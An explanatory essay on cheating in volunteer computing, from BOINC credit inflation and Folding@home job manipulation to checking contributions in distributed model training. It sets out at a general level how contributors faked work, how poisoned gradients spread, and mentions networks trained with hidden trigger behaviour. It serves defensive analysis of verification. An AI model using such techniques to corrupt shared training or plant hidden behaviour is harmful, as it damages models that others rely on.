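The host supplied every variable in this formula, and BOINC's code is public, so anyone could alter the part that produced the scores. In November 2005, a volunteer searched Rosetta@home's public statistics for suspicious computers (stephan_t, 2005, *The cheating thread*). A common type of Pentium 4 usually scored about 1,320 and 1,590, but some hosts with that processor reported 1,735 and 6,562. For a 10,000-second job, the usual scores produce a claim of 16.8 credits, and the higher scores produce a claim of 48.

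Some of these owners had an excuse, because BOINC's standard Linux client gave much lower scores than the Windows one. One volunteer had ten Linux machines that scored 850 to 900, while the same hardware scored 1,500 under Windows. Some Linux users therefore compiled their own clients to claim as much credit as they would have under Windows.

Faster science programs gave volunteers another excuse for inflating their scores. If a volunteer's version of a program finishes a job in a third of the time, the formula grants a third of the credit for the same work. A client that doubles the scores raises this to two-thirds, still less than the standard program would earn. That argument was reasonable at SETI@home, where volunteers had written faster versions. But when the same volunteer ran the standard program on another project, the altered client doubled the claim. A participant named ralic described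 this as "grey cheating", as opposed to inventing the scores outright, and said he could make a very slow computer claim 10,000 credits for one result.

### Should a project repeat jobs to protect credit?

Rosetta@home did not routinely replicate jobs, so it had no second credit claim to compare. In *@Admins*, Rebirther (2005) asked the project to send every job to three hosts and grant each of them the middle claim. A volunteer with about 200 computers on the project replied that the project's 27,000 computers would then do the work of 9,000. He guessed that only 5% or 10% of participants used altered clients. David Baker, the project's leader, had said that it needed perhaps ten times more computing power than it had.

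Supporters of a quorum argued that inflated credit could also reduce the project's computing power by driving volunteers away. Some volunteers bought machines and ran them day and night to compete, and one said that cheating was among his reasons for leaving another project. By the figures in the thread, though, a quorum of three would have left Rosetta@home with more useful computing only if inflated credit would otherwise have driven away more than two-thirds of its computing power. Nobody offered evidence of losses on that scale.

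The demand came up again in December, when PCZ (2005), in *Time to introduce the Quorum System*, asked whether the project wanted to be famous for its science or for how easily people could cheat on credit. Another participant, River~~, pointed out that until shortly before, each job had taken a random starting number from the host's clock, so two honest hosts would have returned different results. A quorum could have compared the credit they claimed but not their scientific results. Jack Schonbrun, answering for the project, said he hoped to find a way to validate credit "without any redundancy".

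Rosetta@home introduced a new credit system in August 2006 that largely averaged out the differences in benchmark scores. Feet1st (2006), in *How to fake out the new credit system*, challenged readers to explain how they would beat it. Volunteers had already discussed picking particular jobs and returning results early with huge credit claims. Early claims have more effect because the average includes few others. One claim of ten times the normal amount raises the average of five claims to 2.8 times normal, but raises the average of 1,000 claims by less than 1%.

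### Whose claim should count?

Projects that already used replication could compare credit claims without extra computing, and they had several ways to decide how much credit to grant when the claims differed. The table assumes that 10% of claims are inflated and that all honest hosts claim the same amount.

| Payment rule | Copies of each job | Jobs that pay too much |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own claim | 1 | 10% |
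| The lower of two claims | 2 | 1% |
| The average of two claims | 2 | 19% |
| The middle of three claims | 3 | 2.8% |

Granting the lower of two credit claims is best at preventing inflation, but it gives too little credit to a Windows user whose job also goes to a Linux machine with a low benchmark score. In the LHC@home thread *Credit awarded calculation* (2011), a volunteer asked the project to switch from granting the lower claim to granting the average.

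Two months later, Conan (2011), in *Faulty Computers or Modified BOINC*, noticed that two LHC@home participants had suddenly reached about a million credits. One of their computers had reported 368.5 million seconds of processor time, or almost 12 years, for a job it had held for less than a day, and claimed 1,965,981.01 credits. The other host with the same job claimed 157.99. The server paid both of them the average, 983,069.50, instead of the lower claim. The validator had accepted both results because it compared only the physics, not the reported processor time.

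Participants disagreed about whether this was cheating. One argued that the owner must have edited the processor time, because the elapsed time looked normal. Another suspected a fault, since the computer had four processor cores and exactly four jobs were affected. The owner of the second host reported his unexpected credit and invited the project to take it back. A volunteer called metalius proposed a sensible compromise of granting the average of two claims when they were close and the lower one when they were not.

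### Credit that does not depend on a claim

Anderson describes two ways to avoid such claims. If all jobs do the same computation, the project can time one on a computer of known speed and grant a fixed amount of credit for each. If a job repeats the same loop an unpredictable number of times, the project can set the credit per iteration and have the validator calculate the total. An owner then gains nothing by overstating the computer's speed. But the iteration count must be part of the output that the validator checks, or a cheat could inflate that instead.

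For other jobs, BOINC developed an adaptive formula, known as CreditNew. It starts from a host's run time multiplied by the top speed of the processors the job uses. This overstates the work, because no program keeps a processor fully busy, and graphics chips usually fall further short than ordinary processors. The server corrects the figure with averages from earlier jobs, as in this example of two hosts that complete the same job:

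- Host A uses an ordinary processor with a top speed of 10 billion operations a second and takes 8,000 seconds. Its starting figure is 80 trillion operations.
- Host B uses a graphics chip with a top speed of 100 billion operations a second and takes 6,000 seconds. Its starting figure is 600 trillion.

Suppose jobs of this size average 100 trillion operations on the ordinary version and 500 trillion on the graphics version. Version normalisation scales every version to the most efficient one, so the server leaves A's figure at 80 and divides B's by five to get 120. Host normalisation then compares each host with others running the same version. If A's jobs typically come out at 80 and B's at 600, before version normalisation, the server multiplies A's figure by 100/80 and B's by 500/600. Both hosts end up with 100 trillion operations and equal credit. (Anderson's paper inverts the two ratios,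 which would widen the gap instead of closing it.) BOINC's weighted average then settles any remaining difference between the claims for a replicated job.

Host normalisation also corrects for inflated speeds. If B's owner triples its reported speed, B's average eventually triples too, and the correction cancels the increase. But the server needs a record of earlier jobs to do this. yoyo (2021), in *CreditNew based on CPU time*, told BOINC's developers that cheats were running jobs meant for eight processor cores on a single core. The jobs took far longer, and the formula granted credit as if all eight cores had been busy throughout. After one or two jobs, the cheats registered the computer as a new host with no history.

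Fixed credit would not have helped yoyo's project, whose jobs could take a minute or several hours. The jobs searched for factors of large numbers by making random choices, so even the same job took a different time on a second computer. Another developer suggested including the random starting number in the job so that a repeat would follow the same path. Eric Korpela of SETI@home said he had considered counting how many cores were really in use, but nobody had been interested.

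Projects also competed with each other, because statistics websites added up each volunteer's credit from all of them. Korpela said Universe@home granted 25 times as much credit as Rosetta@home. Nicolás Alvarez, another participant in the discussion, argued that no formula could make credit fully comparable. For example, a graphics chip might be three times as fast as an ordinary processor on one project's jobs and six times as fast on another's. If both projects grant an ordinary processor 100 credits a day, and each grants the same credit for a job regardless of which device runs it, the graphics chip earns 300 credits a day on the first project and 600 on the second. A volunteer who wants credit will run the chip on the second project, whatever its scientific value.

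### Choosing the jobs that pay best

Folding@home sets the base points for its jobs itself, so its volunteers had no speed claim to inflate. However, it pays a bonus for speed, because a slow job delays the rest of its chain. From the formula in Folding@home's *Points Overview*, the payment for a job is:

points = base points × √(*k* × deadline / time taken)

The constant *k* depends on the project, and the multiplier never falls below one. If *k* is 1, the deadline is four days and the base is 1,000 points, a computer that finishes a job in one day earns 2,000 points. One that takes six hours earns 4,000 points per job and can do four jobs a day, so it earns 16,000 points a day, which is eight times as much for four times the speed.

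The bonus let participants earn more points by getting the right job for their machine. Participants in a Folding@home forum thread called *Question* recalled several ways people had done this. Some computers reported a single core when they asked for work, received a small job, and then ran it on all their cores to earn a large bonus. Others reported more cores than they had, to qualify for big jobs that earned many points. Some owners blocked the addresses of particular servers to receive only the jobs they preferred. The project changed its server settings, shortened deadlines, enlarged some jobs, and cancelled the points of individuals and whole teams.

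Folding@home's *Rules & Policies* now forbid volunteers to influence which jobs they are assigned, mislead the server about their hardware, alter the client, or pause it to manipulate completion times. Volunteers may delete a job if it is unstable or if their computer can't meet the deadline, but not because it earns too few points. A volunteer who drops a job with a four-day deadline to earn a few more points can hold up the whole chain of jobs for four days, because the server doesn't send out a replacement until the deadline passes.

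One forum participant, 7im, called all this "client manipulation" rather than cheating, and said that Folding@home had never awarded points for fake work. Outsiders can't confirm the second claim while the server's tests remain secret. The distinction is still useful because these volunteers returned genuine simulations, which even a perfect check of the results would have accepted.

### When credit became money

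In 2001 Armin Lenz warned that any incentive, including money, would invite cheating. Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency launched in 2013, made BOINC credit worth money. *Breaking and Fixing Gridcoin* (Grothe, Niemann and colleagues, 2017) puts the total value of its coins at $23.4 million in May 2017, and its users' share of BOINC's scientific work up to October 2016 at about 5%.

Gridcoin keeps its records in a blockchain, a shared list of transactions that participants extend one block at a time. Whoever adds a block receives new coins, and receives many more if they have done BOINC work. The amount depends on recent average credit, a daily average in which old credit loses half its weight every week. For each approved project, Gridcoin calculates a participant's share as:

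participant's average / (Gridcoin team's total average × number of approved projects)

If there are 20 approved projects and a participant earns 1% of the team's credit in one of them, that work brings in 0.05% of the total. The formula removes the advantage of choosing projects that grant more credit. If a project grants everyone 25 times as much, the participant's average and the team's average both rise by a factor of 25, and the participant's share stays the same. But a participant who inflates claims within a project still gains a larger share, which reduces the others' shares. A windfall like the one at LHC@home would add more than 90,000 to a participant's daily average, and the participant would benefit for weeks.

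Gridcoin also had to trust the people who kept BOINC's credit records, which had previously affected only volunteers' rankings. Its software checked a participant's average credit against a statistics website, so anyone who controlled that site could create coins at will. The staff of each BOINC project could do something similar by granting credit on their own servers. Grothe and colleagues considered this a weakness in a currency that was supposed to have no central authority.

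Researchers also found two flaws in Gridcoin that outsiders could exploit, and confirmed both in practice. One exposed the email addresses of all registered users. The other let an attacker claim someone else's BOINC work and collect the coins for it. BOINC's validators had correctly accepted the results and granted the credit, but Gridcoin's proof of who owned that credit was too weak.

Grothe and colleagues reported the flaws in September 2016 and proposed changes that would work with the existing system. Gridcoin's developers agreed to fix the flaws, but they implemented the proposals incorrectly, introduced new problems, and then stopped replying. The required version of the software was still vulnerable when the study came out in August 2017. Other Gridcoin developers then contacted the researchers and said they would fix the software in the next release.

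### When does honesty pay?

If participants work for a reward, a project can try to make cheating a bad bargain. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, analysed a system that pays a reward *r* for each accepted job and charges a fine *F* for each false result it detects. If the chance of detection is *p*, a cheat who does no work can expect to earn *r*(1 − *p*) − *Fp* for each fake. This is zero or less when:

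*F* / *r* ≥ (1 − *p*) / *p*

The fine must be at least equal to the reward if the project detects half of all fakes, nine times the reward if it detects a tenth, and 99 times if it detects one in 100. The reward must exceed what an honest job costs the participant, or nobody would take part.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be for most people. An honest participant earns *r* minus the cost of computing, so honesty is the better choice when *p*(*r* + *F*) exceeds that cost. If electricity and wear take up 80% of the reward and the project detects a tenth of fake results, a fine of more than seven rewards is enough. Belenkiy and colleagues used the stricter rule because a project can't know each participant's costs.

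Good guesses make *p* much smaller. If a job's answer is "no" 99% of the time, a cheat who always says "no" is wrong only once in 100 jobs, so even a project that checks every result would need a fine of 99 times the reward. Belenkiy and colleagues solve this with a version of Anderson's extra output, in which the host returns a hash of all its intermediate results.

The project can also have participants check each other by giving a job to two of them and checking the answer itself only if they disagree. If a quarter of participants are always honest, a cheat has a 25% chance of being paired with one, and a fine of three times the reward is enough to deter cheating. If nobody is reliably honest, everyone might settle on the same lazy answer and never disagree. To prevent this, the project can pay a bounty to anyone whose correct answer exposes a false one. If cheats have almost no chance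 of guessing the right answer, a bounty equal to the normal reward makes honesty worthwhile even when everyone else cheats. The bounty must stay below the reward plus the fine, or one person could profit by cheating with one account and exposing it with another.

Fines work less well against a saboteur who is willing to work for nothing. At the minimum fine, cheating breaks even, so a saboteur could fake every job without running out of funds. A project that detects a tenth of fakes would have to raise the fine to 50 times the reward for a job to limit saboteurs to faking about one job in five. Even then, a saboteur who could pay the fines with outside money could exceed that limit.

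### What can a project take from an anonymous volunteer?

A fine works only if the project can collect it, so Belenkiy and colleagues' system gives participants a job only if they have enough credit or money on deposit to pay the fine. An ordinary BOINC volunteer starts with no credit, so the project can refuse to pay for a faked result but can't collect a fine. With no fine, the formula requires a detection rate of 100%, so the project has to check every job.

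Adaptive replication has no fine either. A host that fails a check keeps the credit it earned earlier, which is why the ten-job cycle is profitable. The server accepts an average of nine fakes per cycle, so a fine of nine times the reward for one job would exactly cancel the gain from them.

A volunteer's past credit can serve as the deposit. According to River~~, the mathematics project ZetaGrid checked newcomers intensively and later checked only one job in ten, but it took away all past credit from anyone it caught cheating. At that rate of checking, a volunteer with credit for nine jobs already has enough to lose, and one with several years of credit has far more. This penalty is hard on honest owners of faulty computers. If a host makes random errors in 0.2% of its jobs and the project checks a tenth of them, the host has a 63% chance of losing all its credit within 5,000 jobs. A fine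 of nine rewards for each detected error would take less than 0.2% of the same host's earnings.

Payment in coins makes this kind of deposit harder to keep. A BOINC project can cancel a cheater's credit, but it can't recover Gridcoins that the cheater has already sold. A project that pays participants would have to hold back some of each participant's earnings until it had checked enough of their work. At a detection rate of one in ten, it could check a newcomer's first nine jobs in full, hold the payment for them as a deposit, and return the money when the participant left.

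## How is training a model with strangers' computers different?

Volunteers have trained models in two ways. Some projects give each host a training job that it can finish alone, much like a SETI@home job. In others, all the contributors update one shared set of weights. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) points out that training a single model together takes far more communication and offers no natural way to restart a failed job. Most of the new problems in checking results come from the shared weights, not from machine learning itself.

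### Training jobs that a host can finish alone

MLC@Home was a BOINC project that trained small neural networks. *MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) reports that over 2,200 volunteers with 8,000 computers had trained more than 750,000 of them by April 2021. Clemens wanted many networks of the same shape to study how the training data affect the weights.

In one set of jobs, each host received examples of how a simple machine with eight inputs and eight outputs behaves, and trained a network of 4,364 weights to imitate it. When the loss on a separate set of examples fell below 0.00001, the host uploaded the network. The server then retested the network by its own criteria and kept it only if the loss was still below that limit.

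Rosetta@home's energy check works on the same principle. Finding good weights takes a long training run, but testing them takes very little computing, so the server can check them without a second host. Two honest hosts would return different weights, but the server can accept both as long as both networks imitate the machine.

The test shows that a network works, but not that the host trained it. A cheat could download a network from the published collection, change a few weights slightly and send it back as new. The copy would pass and harm the research, because Clemens was studying how separately trained networks differ. The server also stored training details reported by each host, such as the number of passes through the data, which a test of the finished network can't confirm. A low loss doesn't rule out hidden behaviour either. Clemens had volunteers train another 41,000 networks that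 reversed their next three outputs after a particular sequence of three commands, because such behaviour is hard to detect from the loss. He mentions no faked networks.

An earlier experiment on BOINC used replication instead. *Large Scale Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Volunteer Computing* (2017) describes EXACT, a program that searched for good image-recognition network designs by training many candidates on volunteers' computers. The project discarded results that did not match those from other hosts. Comparing results this way can catch a copied network, which would pass MLC@Home's test, but it requires both hosts to start with the same weights, use the examples in the same order and round their numbers in nearly the same way.

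### Games that volunteers' computers play against themselves

Volunteers have also produced training data for programs that play board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, using some 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for a combined total of about 41 years of computing time. Leela Zero set out to repeat the work for Go with volunteers' graphics cards, and Leela Chess Zero did the same for chess. A volunteer's computer plays games with the current network and uploads them. The central server trains the network on these games and sends out the improved version for the next games.

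KataGo, another Go program, has a public run that continues an official one, which ended in June 2020. The project was still accepting volunteers' work in September 2026, when it stopped supporting client versions older than 1.18.0. Retiring old versions limits how long a bug in one of them can produce bad games.

A server can easily replay a game to check that every move was legal and that the right side won. It is harder to tell whether the volunteer's computer searched as deeply as it should have. A cheat who examined a tenth of the usual number of positions would finish games much faster, and those games would still be legal but would be worse training examples.

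Self-play jobs are only partly independent. No game has to wait for another, but the server trains the network on finished games, and the updated network plays the next ones. A single bad game has little effect. If the server trains on the latest 500,000 games and a cheat supplied 500 of them, 0.1% of the examples are bad. The server can delete those games if it later identifies the cheat, but any networks already trained on them remain affected. Reinforcement learning for language models works similarly, with rollouts (recorded attempts at a task) in place of games. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports a run of this type that trained a 32-billion-weight model across an open network of contributors.

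### Many contributors, one set of weights

The other way of training together began on a small scale in 2021, when Diskin and colleagues trained a Bengali language model called sahajBERT using Hivemind, a software library for averaging gradients over the internet. Each computer calculated gradients at its own pace, and the computers averaged them once they had together processed an agreed number of examples. Forty volunteers contributed 91 devices, of which 15 to 35 were usually active at once, and the organisers added 16 rented ones. The run took eight days.

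To join sahajBERT, people gave the organisers their username on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the organisers added it to an approved list. After logging in, each contributor received a temporary pass. The contributors' computers signed every message they sent each other, so an outsider could not pose as a member. This is much stricter than BOINC's open sign-up and makes it harder for someone to return after a ban. But an approved member could still sign and send a false gradient, because a signature only shows who sent it.

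The company Prime Intellect organised a much larger run, INTELLECT-1, in late 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 providers of computing power trained a model with 10 billion weights in 42 days. Up to 14 nodes took part at once, each with eight H100s, expensive data-centre chips. Each node trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged the total change in its weights with the others.

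Sources differ on who could join INTELLECT-1. Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone" to contribute through the company's platform and promised that using one's own hardware would become easier later. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) classifies the run as open only to approved participants. Both can be true if anyone could offer computing power but the company decided which machines joined. The contributors thanked in the technical report include companies and people identified only by a pseudonym.

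Lidin and colleagues put Psyche, a network from the company Nous Research, in the same category. Psyche's contributors trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights.

Two runs in 2026 opened admission further. Lidin and colleagues' own run, Covenant-72B, let anyone register through a blockchain and submit work. A scoring node, a machine that rates contributions, then chose at most 20 of them in each round. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a run on 330 contributors' nodes, most with consumer graphics cards. Anyone could apply, but an admission server could test each machine's memory and connection, check that it was running an unmodified client, and require its owner to log in.

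| Run | Weights in the model | Contributors | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT (2021) | 17 million | 40 people with 91 devices | Approved usernames |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 30 providers, up to 14 nodes at once | Approved participants |
| Consilience, on Psyche | 40 billion | No figure from Lidin and colleagues | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | At least 70, with about 17 contributing in an average round | Open, but a scoring node selected the contributions |
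| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 nodes | Open to machines that passed the admission checks |

Volunteer training runs have had far fewer contributors than SETI@home's million active participants, partly because of the hardware they need. Contributors to Covenant-72B were expected to have at least eight B200s, a newer data-centre chip than the H100, so hardly anyone could have joined with a home computer. Contributors to Pluralis-8B could use ordinary graphics cards because the model was divided into seven stages and each contributor held only part of it.

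Prime Intellect's and Covenant's contributors each worked alone between exchanges, but Pluralis-8B's contributors depended on each other within a single step. A computer holding one stage of the model processed some text and passed its intermediate results to a computer holding the next. If the first computer sent invented numbers, all the later computers would have trained on them, even those that did their own work correctly.

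Pluralis, the company that ran Pluralis-8B, kept the most sensitive roles for itself. Contributors could hold only the five middle stages, and only the company's computers averaged the weights. Avraham and colleagues say this was to protect against unreliable connections, because a computer that disconnected while averaging would have disrupted the round for everyone. It also prevented a dishonest contributor from altering other people's work while averaging it.

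### A SETI@home job and a training contribution compared

The table compares a SETI@home job with one contribution to a shared set of weights. Folding@home's chained jobs fall between them.

| | SETI@home job | Folding@home job | Contribution to shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one right answer? | Yes, within a small margin | Yes, but only closely matched hosts will agree on it | Yes for a given batch and starting weights, apart from rounding |
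| Are the jobs independent? | Yes | Each waits for the previous job in its chain | Each round starts from everyone's combined work |
| How long can acceptance wait? | Weeks | Days, while one chain stands idle | Minutes |
| How much data moves? | About 350 kilobytes for ten hours of computing | The state of the simulation, so that another host can continue it | Gigabytes an hour |
| What does one accepted falsehood damage? | One band over one stretch of sky | The rest of one chain | The whole model, at least for a while |
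| What does a cheat gain? | Credit | Points, with a bonus for speed | A place in a ranking, sometimes money, and some influence over the model |

Training even a small model on volunteers' computers transfers far more data than SETI@home did. Diskin and colleagues estimated that an average volunteer's device used 6.95 gigabytes of traffic per hour to train sahajBERT. An early SETI@home host used about 35 kilobytes per hour of computing, or about 1/200,000 as much.

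Larger models need heavy compression. In Covenant-72B, each contributor trained for 20 minutes and then sent only one in 64 of the changes to its weights, using 14 bits for each, or about two gigabytes in total for 72 billion weights. Each contributor also downloaded everyone else's changes, up to 37 gigabytes per round. Lidin and colleagues say the exchange took 70 seconds on connections that could upload 110 megabits per second. At that speed the upload alone would take over two minutes, so they probably mean megabytes. The volume also affects checking, because anyone inspecting a contribution has to download it first.

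### Why can't a training run wait for a second opinion?

A SETI@home job can wait weeks for a tie-breaking result without delaying anyone else, but in a shared training run, the other contributors need the new weights before they can start their next round.

If INTELLECT-1 had given every node's work to a second node and compared the results, any disagreement would have required a third run. That run would have taken another 38 minutes while the other nodes waited. If each of 14 contributions had a 1% chance of a mismatch, about 13% of rounds would have been delayed this way. INTELLECT-1's software tolerated much shorter delays than BOINC does. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the others removed it from the group after six seconds without one.

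A training run can usually leave out a doubtful contribution. SETI@home, by contrast, needs a result for each stretch of sky, and a Folding@home chain can't skip a job. In training, the average of 16 honest contributions is nearly as useful as the average of 17, so the organiser can discard one without finding out whether it was false. In each round of Covenant-72B's training, an average of 24.4 contributors submitted work, and the scoring node used an average of 16.9 submissions. Some of the rest were probably honest, but rejecting them wasted only their owners' computing time and didn't delay anyone else.

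A training run can lose only so many contributions. When INTELLECT-1 lost four of its 12 nodes at once, training became less stable, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint. In tests on a smaller model with a billion weights, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the computers took part in averaging, and that it recovered once the failing ones had been removed. The 85% figure may not apply to runs in which every contributor restarts from the same weights, because the computers in these tests kept training after they missed an exchange, so their copies of the model drifted apart. Still, a project that rejected half of its contributions in some rounds would probably have trouble.

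### How far does one false contribution spread?

A false contribution changes the weights that everyone uses next. The harm depends on what the cheat sends. Someone who wants credit without doing the work might send all zeros. If one of 17 contributors does this, the average change is about 6% smaller than it should be, and training slows down a little.

Large numbers are much more dangerous in model training. In the earlier example of a training step, three contributors' slopes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 moved a weight from 2.00 to 1.96. If the third had sent 700, by mistake or on purpose, the average would have been 233.5 and the weight would have moved to −21.35. With a plain average, any single contributor can move a weight this way, and no SETI@home host had that kind of power.

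Training can repair some of the damage from a bad update, because honest contributors calculate their next gradients from the worse weights, and those gradients tend to push the weights back. Suppose that each round removes a tenth of the distance between a weight and its best value. An error of 1 would shrink to about 0.12 after 20 rounds. But if a cheat adds an error of 0.1 in every round, the total error builds up to 1. A persistent cheat therefore does much more harm than an occasional faulty graphics card, even if each false contribution is small. Someone who wants to damage the model can also choose errors that honest training is unlikely to correct.

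If the organiser later discovers a serious falsehood in an update, removing it takes far more work than repeating one SETI@home job or part of one Folding@home chain. Every contributor has been building on that update, so the only sure remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and discard everything since. For INTELLECT-1 at full size, going back one day would have thrown away 112 chip-days of work, nearly all of it honest.

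### What is there to gain?

Contributors to model training still have rank as a motive to cheat. At the end of the sahajBERT run, the organisers published a leaderboard of the people who had processed the most examples, which Diskin and colleagues found highly engaging. Pluralis-8B also ranked its contributors publicly. Covenant-72B rewarded people for contributing computing power. Avraham and colleagues hope that contributors to future runs will jointly own the resulting model, in which case faked work could earn someone a share in it.

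False reports of work can affect the training itself, unlike inflated credit claims at BOINC projects. In Pluralis-8B, each computer reported how many examples it had processed, and the group moved to the next step when the reported total for a stage reached 2,048. When the company's computers averaged the copies of that stage's weights, they counted each copy in proportion to its number of examples.

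If an altered client had reported 1,024 examples per step without processing any, the group would have moved on after only 1,024 real examples, and the cheat's copy of the weights would have counted for half of the average. The check for modified software was meant to keep such clients out, but the client ran on the contributor's own computer, so the organiser faced the same problem as Folding@home did with its secret code. The organiser could more safely count the examples it sends out and ignore the contributor's own figure.

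### Which differences come from sharing the weights?

Several rows of the comparison would be quite different for a project like MLC@Home. Its jobs were independent, and its server had no time limit for testing a network. A network with 4,364 weights takes up about 17 kilobytes, and the larger ones, with about 137,000 weights, take up roughly 550 kilobytes, not much more than an early SETI@home job. A fake that got through spoiled only one entry in a collection of hundreds of thousands, and Clemens could have deleted it without retraining the others. The short deadlines, heavy traffic and damage to other people's work all come from having volunteers share one set of weights.

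Self-play projects share only the last of these problems, in a milder form. Volunteers never send weights to each other, and the server can set a suspicious game aside indefinitely because there are plenty of others to train on. Bad games can still weaken a network that everyone then uses. The organiser can limit this by playing each new network against the previous one before sending it out.

The motive for cheating depends on what the project offers, not on how it divides the work. A project like MLC@Home could pay for each network, and a shared run could offer only thanks. The exception is influence over a model, which a contributor gets automatically in a shared run and, to a lesser degree, by submitting games for training. A host that trains a separate network for a collection influences only that network.

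Two honest MLC@Home hosts that start with different random weights will finish with different networks, both of them acceptable. But once the organiser of a run with shared weights has fixed the starting weights, the batch and the calculation, every honest computer should get the same gradient, apart from rounding. The run therefore has a definite result to check each contribution against, although there is little time for the check.

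## Can training work be checked by repeating it?

In a training run with shared weights, an organiser can check a contribution by having a second computer repeat the work, as SETI@home did with its jobs. But the second computer will get the same answer only if it starts from exactly the same point and does its arithmetic in the same way.

### What a checker needs

To repeat one contribution, a checker needs five things:

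- The weights that the contributor started from.
- The data that the organiser assigned to the contributor, in the same order.
- The random seed, a number from which a program derives all its random choices. Many training programs switch off randomly chosen parts of the model at each step, and the checker has to switch off the same parts.
- The optimiser's state. The simple rule of subtracting the slope times the learning rate ignores earlier steps, but large models usually train with a rule such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. Together these take up twice as much space as the weights.
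- Arithmetic that rounds in the same way as the contributor's.

Sharing the seed is not always enough to repeat a training run exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) studied how an outside auditor could repeat a run. Given the same seed, five types of graphics chip produced identical lists of random numbers only up to 40,960 entries. With one more entry, one type of chip gave different numbers from the rest. They solved the problem by generating long lists in shorter pieces.

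### What repeating the work costs

Repeating every contribution halves a run's capacity, while repeating a random 5% increases the computing by about 5%. For INTELLECT-1 at its full size of 14 nodes, a 5% check would have meant repeating an average of 0.7 contributions per round, which one extra node could have handled.

A checker can spend as long downloading as computing. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 280 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so a checker that doesn't already have it needs about 37 minutes to download it at one gigabit per second. The running averages kept by the Adam optimiser add 560 gigabytes and 75 minutes. A checker that follows the run from the start already has the shared weights, but if the contributor keeps its optimiser state between rounds, the checker still needs that state, which a cheating contributor could also fabricate.

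The checker could save time by repeating only part of a contribution. If an INTELLECT-1 node had saved its full state every ten steps, a checker with the same hardware could have repeated ten steps in about four minutes, instead of all 100 in 38 minutes. But it would first have had to download a saved state of about 120 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second. And if a node had faked only ten steps, the checker would have missed it nine times out of ten.

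### Accepting first and checking later

The other contributors can't wait for a second result, so the organiser has to use a contribution before checking it. To do this, the organiser must keep a record of each round's starting weights, the assigned data and every contribution, along with checkpoints the run can return to.

Suppose that a node in INTELLECT-1 had faked every contribution and the organiser had checked 5% of them. On average, the run would have accepted 19 fakes before a check exposed the node in round 20. The organiser would then have had to repeat the node's earlier contributions to find out when it started cheating. Going back 20 rounds would have thrown away almost 13 hours of everyone's work. It would also have required storing 20 checkpoints, which would take up about 2.4 terabytes, or 17 terabytes for a model with 70 billion weights.

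Rollback makes sense when false contributions have done damage to the model that further training won't repair. If the node had sent only zeros, however, each of the 20 updates would have been about 7% too small, and the run would have lost roughly one and a half rounds of progress. Removing the node and continuing would then have been far better than repeating 20 rounds.

### Why graphics chips disagree

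A graphics chip splits a long sum into thousands of small calculations and runs them at once. Chips differ in the number and size of their processing units and in how quickly they fetch data, so they add the parts in different orders. The order affects the rounding, as in the earlier example of adding 0.004 twice to 1.00. According to Srivastava and colleagues, software settings can make one type of chip repeat its own results exactly, but can't make those results match another type's.

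Even the same chip may give different results if its workload changes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even with random sampling turned off.

During training, these differences carry over into every later step. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on different chips and found an average distance of 1.1 between the final weights. When they changed the order of the training data instead, the distance was 133. The choice of chip therefore affects the weights much less than the order of the data does, and there is no reason to think that one chip's model is worse. But a checker that requires identical weights would reject honest trainers along with cheats.

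The checker could accept results that match within a margin, as SETI@home did. Proof-of-learning, a 2021 method, compares saved weights in this way, but later researchers forged its records. A margin wide enough to allow for differences between honest computers may also be wide enough for an attack. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that one computer in a group running a language model could stop the model from answering by making changes no larger than those differences.

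Homogeneous redundancy would remove the need for a margin, but a checker with a matching graphics card may be hard to find in a run that uses many kinds of card. Two other methods let different chips produce identical results.

### Adding numbers in a fixed order

Gensyn, a company building a network for machine learning on outsiders' computers, makes every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's software library, RepOps, and a procedure, also called Verde, for settling disagreements between computers that use the library.

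Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. Each number in the resulting table is the sum of many products. RepOps fixes the order in which a chip adds the products for each number, but lets the chip calculate the numbers themselves in any order. Chips that follow the same standard for 32-bit arithmetic then get identical answers.

Verde gives the same job to at least two contributors and compares hashes of their results. If the hashes differ, a referee can find out who is wrong without repeating the whole job. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and both contributors saved a checkpoint every 400 steps:

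1. Both send the hashes of their 20 checkpoints. The first six match and the seventh doesn't, so the error lies in the 400 steps between them.
2. Both repeat those 400 steps and send a hash after every 20. They then repeat the 20 steps in which the error lies and send a hash after each one, which leaves a single disputed step.
3. Both send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree. If they agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee calculates it and rejects the contributor with the wrong answer.

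The contributors repeat 420 steps, or about 5% of the job. With 100 checkpoints instead of 20, they would repeat about 1%, but storing the checkpoints for a model with eight billion weights would take a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

Verde's main advantage over voting is that one honest contributor to a job can defeat any number of cheats. It fails when every contributor to the job returns the same wrong result. If 10% of contributors return an identical fake, Verde with two contributors per job accepts it for 1% of jobs, while a quorum of two with a tie-breaker accepts it for 2.8%. If 60% are cheats and each job goes to three contributors, Verde accepts the fake for about 22% of jobs and a majority vote accepts it for 65%. A shared run still needs rollback, because a dispute can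 begin only after the work is finished.

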